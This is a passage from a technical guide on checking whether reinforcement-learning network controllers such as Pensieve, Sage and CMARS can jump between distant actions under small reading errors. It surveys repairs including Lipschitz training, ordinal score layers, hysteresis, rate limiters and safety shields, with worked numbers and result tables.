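Once a rerun on the deployed policy has confirmed the jump, the engineer has to find out whether the state can occur. A verifier that works on a box treats the features as independent, but in a real system they often are not. A four-second video segment at Pensieve's lowest bitrate contains about 1,200 kilobits. A counterexample with a throughput of 1,000 kilobits per second and a download time of half a second would mean a segment of 500 kilobits, which Pensieve never requests. The shift can also be impossible. If the player computes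 throughput by dividing a segment's size by its download time, a timing error cannot raise both readings, because overstating the time lowers the throughput.

*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) describes the same problem in Sage, a congestion controller with 69 input features. A gradient attack on those features can produce an input that combines a fully used link with massive packet loss on an uncongested one, a combination no real queue can produce. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki therefore search over network conditions, such as bandwidth and loss at each moment, and let the simulated or emulated network generate the feature values.

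A state that is missing from the training data can still occur in operation. Zangooei and colleagues describe the counterexamples to CMARS's monotonicity rules as corner cases that seem underrepresented in training but matter in operation. With a model of the environment, an engineer can sometimes determine whether a counterexample can occur. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) starts with boxes of possible states and uses the controller and the system's dynamics to compute, step by step, which states can follow. The resulting boxes contain every state that the system can reach from the starting boxes, and usually some that it cannot. A counterexample outside all of them therefore cannot occur, but one inside may or may not be reachable.

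If the state can occur, the next step is to establish how harmful the jump is, and a longer jump is not always worse. CMARS's jump from 3 units to 29 happens when few devices are active, traffic is minimal and no service guarantee has recently been broken. Giving one group nearly all the radio blocks is wasteful, but the other groups may need few of them then. The jump from 9 units to 1 happens when queues are about half full, many devices are active and the group has already missed some of its guarantees. Cutting the group to one unit then is likely to hurt its users. This is a judgement based on the descriptions of the two states, because the researchers did not simulate the effects of either jump.

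The simulation should also include a good alternative policy, to separate avoidable losses from those caused by bad conditions. Hè and colleagues measure regret, the difference between a controller's performance and that of the best of several hand-written algorithms under the same conditions. On a fast link with occasional packet loss, Sage reached 94 percent less throughput than BBR, a widely used algorithm. The link could carry the traffic, so Sage's decisions caused the shortfall. In a complete outage both would fail, and the regret would be near zero. A better algorithm may exist outside the set, so the measured regret is a lower limit on the avoidable loss.

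Their search found conditions in which Pensieve, Sage and a load balancer called Park each lost 43 to 64 percent of the achievable performance. These losses come from whole sequences of difficult network conditions, so they do not measure the effect of a flip. The study did not test how the controllers respond to small errors in their readings. Zangooei and colleagues tested responses to such errors, but only for single decisions. Neither study measured how much a flip degrades service for users, or how often flips would occur in normal use.

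Whether a jump persists depends on the next input. After CMARS allocates 29 units, the group's service record and the free resources change, and the policy may return to 3 units at the next decision. It may also alternate between 3 and 29 units as long as the readings stay near the boundary. The simplest way to test this is to run the simulator with new errors at every step.

Amir and colleagues use k-induction, which can sometimes give a proof. Adapted to this question, the method has the verifier search for k consecutive states, each of which violates the tolerance and leads to the next. If no such sequence exists, no run can contain more than k − 1 violations in a row. If the verifier finds one that starts in a state the system may never reach, the result is inconclusive, and the engineer has to try a larger k. Each extra step adds more copies of the network to the query, and the method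 needs a model of how the environment responds. Hè and colleagues consider such a model out of reach for Sage, since it would have to include the operating system's packet scheduling, the queues and the changing link over hundreds of round trips.

The answers determine what has to change, and how much of the verification the engineer has to repeat.

| Finding | What to change | Queries to run again |
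|---|---|---|
| The state cannot occur | The region, by adding the physical rule that excludes it | Those that were unsafe or unknown |
| The state can occur, but readings never err that much | ε for the features concerned | Those that were unsafe or unknown |
| The jump does no harm, even if it repeats | The tolerance, for that pair of actions in that part of the region | That pair, over the rest of the region |
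| The jump does harm | The policy | All of them |

Safe verdicts still hold after the first two changes because a pair that is impossible in a region is also impossible in a smaller region or with a smaller ε. An unsafe query needs a new search even if the change excludes its counterexample, since a solver normally stops at the first one it finds and there may be others. The engineer should exclude a state or accept a jump only for a reason they would have accepted before seeing the verdict. Otherwise they could trim the region around each counterexample until every query is safe, without making the policy any safer.

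## Repairing a policy whose action changes too much

If a harmful jump can occur in use, the engineer has to change how the system picks its actions. They can retrain the network, give it a different output layer, change the rule that turns its scores into an action, or add a program that corrects the action afterwards. The first two produce new weights, so the engineer has to run every query again. The last two keep the same weights, but the engineer then has to check the network together with the new rule or program.

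### Training the network to keep its scores apart

The bounds that certify single states can also guide training. RADIAL, a method from 2021, calculates how far the chosen action's Q-value could fall and each rival's could rise under a perturbation of up to ε. It then adds a penalty wherever the two come too close. Let D be the lead of action i over rival j without perturbation, low_i the lower bound for i and high_j the upper bound for j. If i leads, the penalty is

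D · max(0, high_j − low_i + D/2).

Suppose action i has a Q-value of 8.0 and action j has 7.0, and a perturbation can move each by up to 0.4. The lower bound for i is then 7.6 and the upper bound for j is 7.4. The gap between them is 0.2, but the method requires 0.5, so the penalty is 0.3. If j has a Q-value of 7.98 instead, a perturbation can flip the action much more easily, but the penalty is only 0.016 because D is just 0.02. This smaller penalty makes sense for protecting reward, since two actions with nearly equal values are almost interchangeable if the values are right.

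A tolerance may forbid a jump between two actions even when their Q-values are nearly equal. To train for a tolerance, the engineer could sum the penalty over the forbidden actions only and require the chosen action's score to exceed each of theirs by a fixed gap. This distorts Q-values that should be nearly equal, so it suits networks whose scores only have to rank the actions.

Nie and colleagues train a network with a built-in Lipschitz bound of 1. They first run an ordinary policy without perturbation and record 100,000 of its choices for each video game. The new network learns to imitate those choices and to widen its margin wherever it agrees with the recorded action. The weight on imitation falls during training, so the network learns the task first and wider margins later. Their stated goal is a margin of at least 2ε in every state. On a connected region, only a constant policy can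 reach that goal, so the training can only move towards it.

The table gives results for three Atari games, with ε as a share of the brightness range. The attack took ten gradient steps per decision. The last column gives the share of decisions during play that provably stay the same under any perturbation of up to 1/255.

| Game | Training | Reward, no attack | Reward, ε = 1/255 | Reward, ε = 5/255 | Certified decisions (%) |
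|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Standard | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 99.82 |
| Freeway | Lipschitz network | 33.9 | 33.8 | 33.9 | 99.94 |
| RoadRunner | Standard | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 | 99.42 |
| RoadRunner | Lipschitz network | 43,697 | 44,596 | 40,905 | 99.98 |
| BankHeist | Standard | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 0 | 0 |
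| BankHeist | RADIAL | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,182.5 | 98.17 |
| BankHeist | Lipschitz network | 1,323.8 | 1,325.6 | 1,317.8 | 99.69 |

RADIAL and the Lipschitz network both kept nearly all their reward under attacks of size 1/255. Neither lost much reward without an attack, though the Lipschitz network lost a little in two simpler control tasks, MountainCar and LunarLander. RADIAL's training covered changes of up to 1/255, and its reward in RoadRunner fell by almost half at 5/255.

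These results don't show that a policy meets a tolerance. Joystick commands have no order, so the study doesn't measure the distance between actions. The certificates also cover only the states that came up in play. Even when 99.98 percent of decisions are certified, one in 5,000 is not, or about one every five and a half minutes at 15 decisions a second.

Choosing the Lipschitz bound takes some trial and error. In the Pong tests by Barbara and colleagues, an ordinary network scored 20.1 out of 21, and in some places its outputs changed at a rate of at least 738. A network of Sandwich layers with a bound of 10 scored 19.5. Attacks had to be larger to make it lose than to make the ordinary network lose: more than ten times as large when limited by straight-line distance, and about five times as large when limited on each pixel. With spectral normalisation, even a bound of 100 lowered the score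 to 14.8.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) presents CAR-DQN, a training method for discrete actions. Under one attack on Freeway, it earned 60 percent more reward than earlier methods, and policies trained for small perturbations also remained robust to larger ones. Reward with and without attacks rose together during training. The paper attributes the weaker results of earlier methods to robustness penalties that pull the network away from the task and towards worse actions.

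However, training against attacks greatly reduced the simulated walking robots' normal return. Those robots had continuous actions, as did the policies in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024). The method in that paper penalises the size of the set of actions that a perturbation could cause, and verifiers could then handle perturbations up to nine times as large as after standard training. Shrinking the set of logits does not have the same effect on an argmax policy, because two very different actions can still tie within a small set.

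After any such training, the engineer has to measure the normal reward again and attack the policy with methods that the training did not use. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library for such tests, includes an attack that changes only the two most influential features at each step instead of shifting every feature slightly.

### Retraining on counterexamples

If a verifier has found only a few violations, the engineer can train on those directly. Each violation is a pair of neighbouring inputs whose actions differ by more than the permitted change, but it doesn't show which action is wrong. In the CMARS case, the policy allocated 9 units at one input and 1 unit at its neighbour. A simulator might show that 9 is right at both. If the right action is unknown, the engineer can add a penalty that applies until the two actions are within the permitted change and allows either one to move.

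A penalty on one pair of inputs may only shift the decision boundary slightly, so that the same jump happens between another pair. It is better to train on many inputs around each counterexample, run the verifier again, and add any new counterexamples it finds. This loop is not guaranteed to end. Further training can also make safe queries unsafe, as it did for some of Pensieve's. Penalising jumps can also reduce reward, as it did for the sepsis policy, although that penalty covered consecutive doses rather than neighbouring inputs.

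An engineer can also look for side effects by comparing the repaired policy with the old one. Zangooei and colleagues note that their two-copy method can compare two different policies, for example to find inputs where a policy and a safe baseline choose very different actions. The engineer can put the old network in one copy and the repaired one in the other, give both identical inputs, and use the same queries to find where the repair changed the action by more than intended.

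### One score instead of one per action

When the output layer has a separate logit for each action, two distant levels can tie for the highest logit. Forcing every logit to rise with a feature does not help. Suppose the logit for 1,200 kilobits per second is 2x and the logit for 1,850 is x + 0.5, where x is the throughput. Both logits rise with throughput, but the policy switches from the higher bitrate to the lower one as x rises past 0.5.

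The alternative is a network with a single output, g(x), and a list of increasing thresholds. The policy takes the lowest action if g is below the first threshold, the next action if g is between the first and the second, and so on. As g rises, the action moves up one level at a time.

This makes strict monotonicity easy to build in. If every path from the throughput feature to g has only non-negative weights and every activation is a ReLU, higher throughput can never lower g or, therefore, the bitrate. However, such a network can't learn a score that rises quickly with throughput and then levels off, only one that rises steadily or ever more steeply. Activations that level off, such as the hyperbolic tangent, remove this restriction, but many verifiers don't support them. Monotonicity also doesn't prevent large jumps in the right direction, so the robustness queries are still needed.

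Weinberger and Cugliari (2025), in *Une approche policy-gradient pour des actions ordinales*, use thresholds in a policy that sets the tint of electrochromic glasses. The glasses have four levels, from clear to dark, and a light sensor. With ordered thresholds τ_j and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), the probability of choosing level j or lower is

P(action ≤ j) = σ(τ_j − g(x)).

The probability of a single level is the difference between two neighbouring values of this formula. In simulations of a wearer who sometimes corrects the tint, these policies learned faster than softmax policies, ended with better rewards and varied less between runs. However, the simulated wearer's preferences followed the same kind of formula, which favours the method. In a second test, on eight standard control tasks with each action split into 17 levels, the policies matched or slightly beat a continuous policy, but neither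 test counted flips.

The paper describes this design as structurally robust because no training update can scramble the order of the actions. But the most probable level can still jump. With three levels and thresholds at −0.1 and 0.1, the probabilities at g = 0 are 0.475, 0.050 and 0.475, so an argmax policy switches between the lowest and highest levels there and never picks the middle one. The middle level can be the most probable only if the thresholds are more than 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, apart. Training also sets the thresholds, and nothing ensures that it keeps them that far apart. The deployed program should therefore compare g with the thresholds directly and ignore the probabilities.

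Earlier ordinal designs have a similar gap, because they don't guarantee that the action probabilities have a single peak. *Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization* (2019) turns the logit of each action j into a number s_j between 0 and 1. The final score of action i adds log s_j for every action j up to i and log(1 − s_j) for every action above it. Subtracting the final score of one action from that of the next leaves only the next action's original logit. That logit can be positive or negative, so the final scores can still have two peaks. *Discretizing Continuous Action Space with Unimodal Probability Distributions for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out this problem and uses the Poisson distribution instead. The probability of level k is then λ/k times that of level k − 1. This ratio falls as k rises, so the probabilities climb to one peak and then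 fall. The most probable level changes only when λ passes a whole number, which makes λ a single score with evenly spaced thresholds.

A single score can still change steeply, but it is much simpler to check. To move the action up by more than t levels, g has to cross t + 1 thresholds. If no permitted shift can change g by more than the smallest distance spanned by t + 1 consecutive thresholds, the tolerance holds over the whole region. With thresholds 1 apart, a rate of change of at most 20 and ε = 0.01, g moves by at most 0.2, so the action moves by at most one level. SABRE, the verifier that bounds how far one output can change between two runs, checks this kind of property without a list of action pairs.

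This output layer suits bitrates and doses, where the intermediate levels are acceptable. It would be a mistake for the vehicle in front of the obstacle, because a single score running from left to right has to pass through "straight ahead", which steers the vehicle into the obstacle.

### Choosing the best worst case

If the engineer can't retrain the network but knows how large the reading errors can be, the program can allow for those errors at each decision. CARRL, a method for Q-value policies, assumes the true state may be anywhere within ε of the reading. For each action, it finds the lowest Q-value over those states, then picks the action whose lowest value is highest.

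The valve example with c = 0.45 shows the effect if we treat its scores as Q-values. An ordinary argmax jumps from shut to fully open at x = 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the lowest possible values are 0.9 − x for shut, x − 0.1 for fully open and still 0.45 for half open, because its value doesn't depend on the reading. Choosing the action with the highest of these values gives half open between x = 0.45 and 0.55. This replaces the four-level jump with two jumps of two levels, and a shift of up to 0.1 can't cross both.

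If the readings are accurate, this caution loses value. At x = 0.46 the rule keeps the valve half open, which is worth 0.45, although shutting it would be worth 0.54. The rule also can't help where no middle option is good, as with the vehicle on the centre line. The worst cases for left and right mirror each other, so the choice still depends on the sign of the reading. The argument against zero tolerance applies to both examples because it covers any rule whose action depends only on the current reading.

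The program needs bounds on every action's Q-value before each decision. Everett (2021) explains in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that tighter bounds take longer to compute, and that exact calculation is often too slow for networks of a reasonable size. Loose bounds can make a safe action look dangerous, and Everett reports that tighter bounds made the resulting controllers less cautious.

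To recheck the tolerance, the engineer has to verify the rule that compares the worst cases. Simple interval bounds consist of weighted sums and ReLUs, so the engineer can encode them in the query as a larger network, though this adds ReLUs to each copy.

### Keeping the current action until another is clearly better

When two opposite choices are equally good, the harm comes from switching back and forth between them. Hysteresis prevents this by having the policy switch one way at a different place from where it switches back. De Priester and colleagues add it to an existing policy in four steps, shown here for the vehicle that crashed into the obstacle.

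1. They divide the space into a part where the policy steers left and a part where it steers right. The two parts share only the critical points.
2. They run the system backwards in time from the neighbourhood of those points and add the states it reaches to each part, so that the parts overlap.
3. They train a separate policy on each enlarged part, starting from the original policy.
4. They add a memory of which policy is in control. The other one takes over only when the reading leaves the first one's part.

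Inside the overlap, the vehicle keeps to the side it has already chosen. The extra training should take no more computation than the original training, because neither policy has to learn the abrupt change from left to right.

The test used noise of 0.1 and five starting positions, from y = −0.15 to 0.15. With the same noise, the original deep Q-learning policy crashed near the critical points, while the repaired one passed the obstacle every time, whichever policy was in control at the start. The vehicle could pass the obstacle on either side from both y = −0.055 and y = 0.055, so the overlap was at least 0.11 wide.

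The paper concludes that the controller is robust because 0.11 exceeds 0.1. But if the errors range from −0.1 to 0.1, two readings of the same position can differ by 0.2. One reading can then fall beyond each edge of an overlap of 0.11, and the control could still switch back and forth. The overlap should be wider than twice the largest error. The published overlap may be that wide, since 0.11 is only a lower limit.

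A simpler version needs no retraining. The program keeps action i until another action's logit exceeds i's by at least h. If no logit changes faster than L and no reading errs by more than ε, the gap between two logits can differ by at most 4Lε between two readings of the same state. Switching away and back requires the gap to change by at least 2h, so if h is above 2Lε, the policy cannot switch back and forth while the state stays the same. In the valve example, L is 1, and an error of 0.01 needs an h just above 0.02. For the steep CMARS network, the same error needs an h about twice the winning logit in the reported state, so the policy would hardly ever change its action. Hysteresis therefore fixes near-ties, but networks with steep logits still need retraining.

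Holding an action also delays changes that the system needs. A balancing policy that switches only when another action scores clearly higher lets the pole swing further before pushing back. When the policy does switch, the change in action can be as large as it was without holding.

### Limiting the change per step

A rate limiter restricts how far the action can move from one decision to the next. With a limit of two units per step, a CMARS allocation needs 13 steps to get from 3 units to 29. If one bad reading causes the jump, the allocation only moves from 3 to 5 and can return at the next decision. If demand has surged, users wait 13 steps for the full allocation.

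The limiter restricts how much the action can change at each step, but the network remains as sensitive to its input as before. A lasting input error therefore still causes the full jump, but over more steps. Suppose two identical systems start at 3 units, and a small constant sensor error makes one network output 29 while the other outputs 3. The systems are 2 units apart after one step and 26 units apart after 13 steps.

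Random errors can also add up. If noise makes the network output 3 units half the time and 29 the other half, each decision moves the allocation up or down by 2. An allocation that starts in the middle of the range will typically have drifted about 10 units after 25 decisions.

The intermediate levels must also be safe, which again rules out using a limit for the vehicle in front of the obstacle. Some changes must be exempt from the limit, such as stopping a drug when a blood count falls too low. For a bitrate, the engineer might limit only increases, because a quick drop prevents a stall.

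Like hysteresis, a limiter gives the policy a memory, so every check must include the previous action as an input. As with the givinostat doses, a limit of r levels per step guarantees a tolerance of 2r for readings that share a previous action, which answers many queries without a solver. This guarantee covers only a single decision, so the engineer still has to run the closed loop with both constant and random errors. Retraining the network with the limiter in place and the previous action among its features also helps. Otherwise the network keeps outputting changes that the limiter holds back, and may overshoot once they take effect.

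### Replacing unsafe actions

If some actions can lead to a collision or another forbidden state, a shield can block them. It is a separate program that checks each action before the system carries it out. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual rule. Let F(x, a) be all the states that could follow if the system takes action a in state x, and let C be the states from which a fallback controller can keep the system safe. The shield then applies

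a, if every state in F(x, a) lies in C,

and otherwise an action from the fallback controller. If the system starts in C, it never leaves. The guarantee holds for any network, so a retrained policy doesn't need a new safety proof as long as the model behind F still covers everything the real system can do.

The rule assumes that the shield is given the true state. If readings can be wrong, the shield has to check the action for every state that could have produced the reading. The last point at which the vehicle could turn away from the centre line was x = 0.7. If the reading of its sideways position may be off by 0.1, the shield has to step in by x = 0.6, when even a vehicle 0.1 on the wrong side can still get clear. The shield must then store the chosen side, because a later reading near zero would not determine which side to take.

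Most shields interfere only when the next action is unsafe. Jin and colleagues warn that the system can then oscillate at the edge of the safe set, as the policy keeps moving it outwards and the shield keeps moving it back, or get stuck and never finish its task. The fallback action may also be safe but poor. Their own shield looks several steps ahead. If the policy would lead to an unsafe action within that horizon, a program simulates the next steps with the shield active and updates a temporary copy of the Q-values, so that the system picks a good safe action early. In grid worlds, even a short horizon could be enough to find the best path. The method stores Q-values in a table over a finite set of states, so this result is weak evidence for how it would work on a network with 25 continuous features.

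A shield does not limit flips between two safe actions, and it adds a new boundary where it starts to override the policy. If the specification includes a tolerance, the engineer has to check it for the policy and shield together. Logging the share of decisions the shield replaces in operation is useful, because a rise means that the policy is running in conditions it can't handle.

### Matching the repair to the failure

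The repairs can be combined. For example, a dosing policy could use a single score with a limited rate of change and have a shield that stops treatment when a blood count is too low.

| Failure found | Repair to try first | Main cost | What to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits change steeply with the input | Lipschitz-bounded network, or training on score bounds | Lower normal reward if the limit is too tight | All queries, and reward with and without attacks |
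| A few isolated violations | Retraining on counterexamples | New violations elsewhere | All queries, and differences from the old policy |
| Distant levels tie although the middle ones are acceptable | One score with ordered thresholds | Retraining, and no way to skip the middle levels | How far the score can change within ε |
| The action moves in the wrong direction | One score with non-negative weights | Fewer shapes the score can take | Robustness queries |
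| A reading error leads to a costly action and a safer one exists | Choice by worst-case value | Caution when readings are accurate, and computation at every decision | Queries on the worst-case rule, and decision time |
| The policy alternates between two good opposite actions | Hysteresis | Later switches | Closed-loop runs from each starting action |
| Single bad readings cause large jumps and the levels between are safe | Rate limiter | Delay in an emergency | Closed-loop runs with constant and random errors |
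| Some actions lead to a forbidden state | Shield | A reliable model and a fallback controller | The model, the reward and the share of replaced actions |
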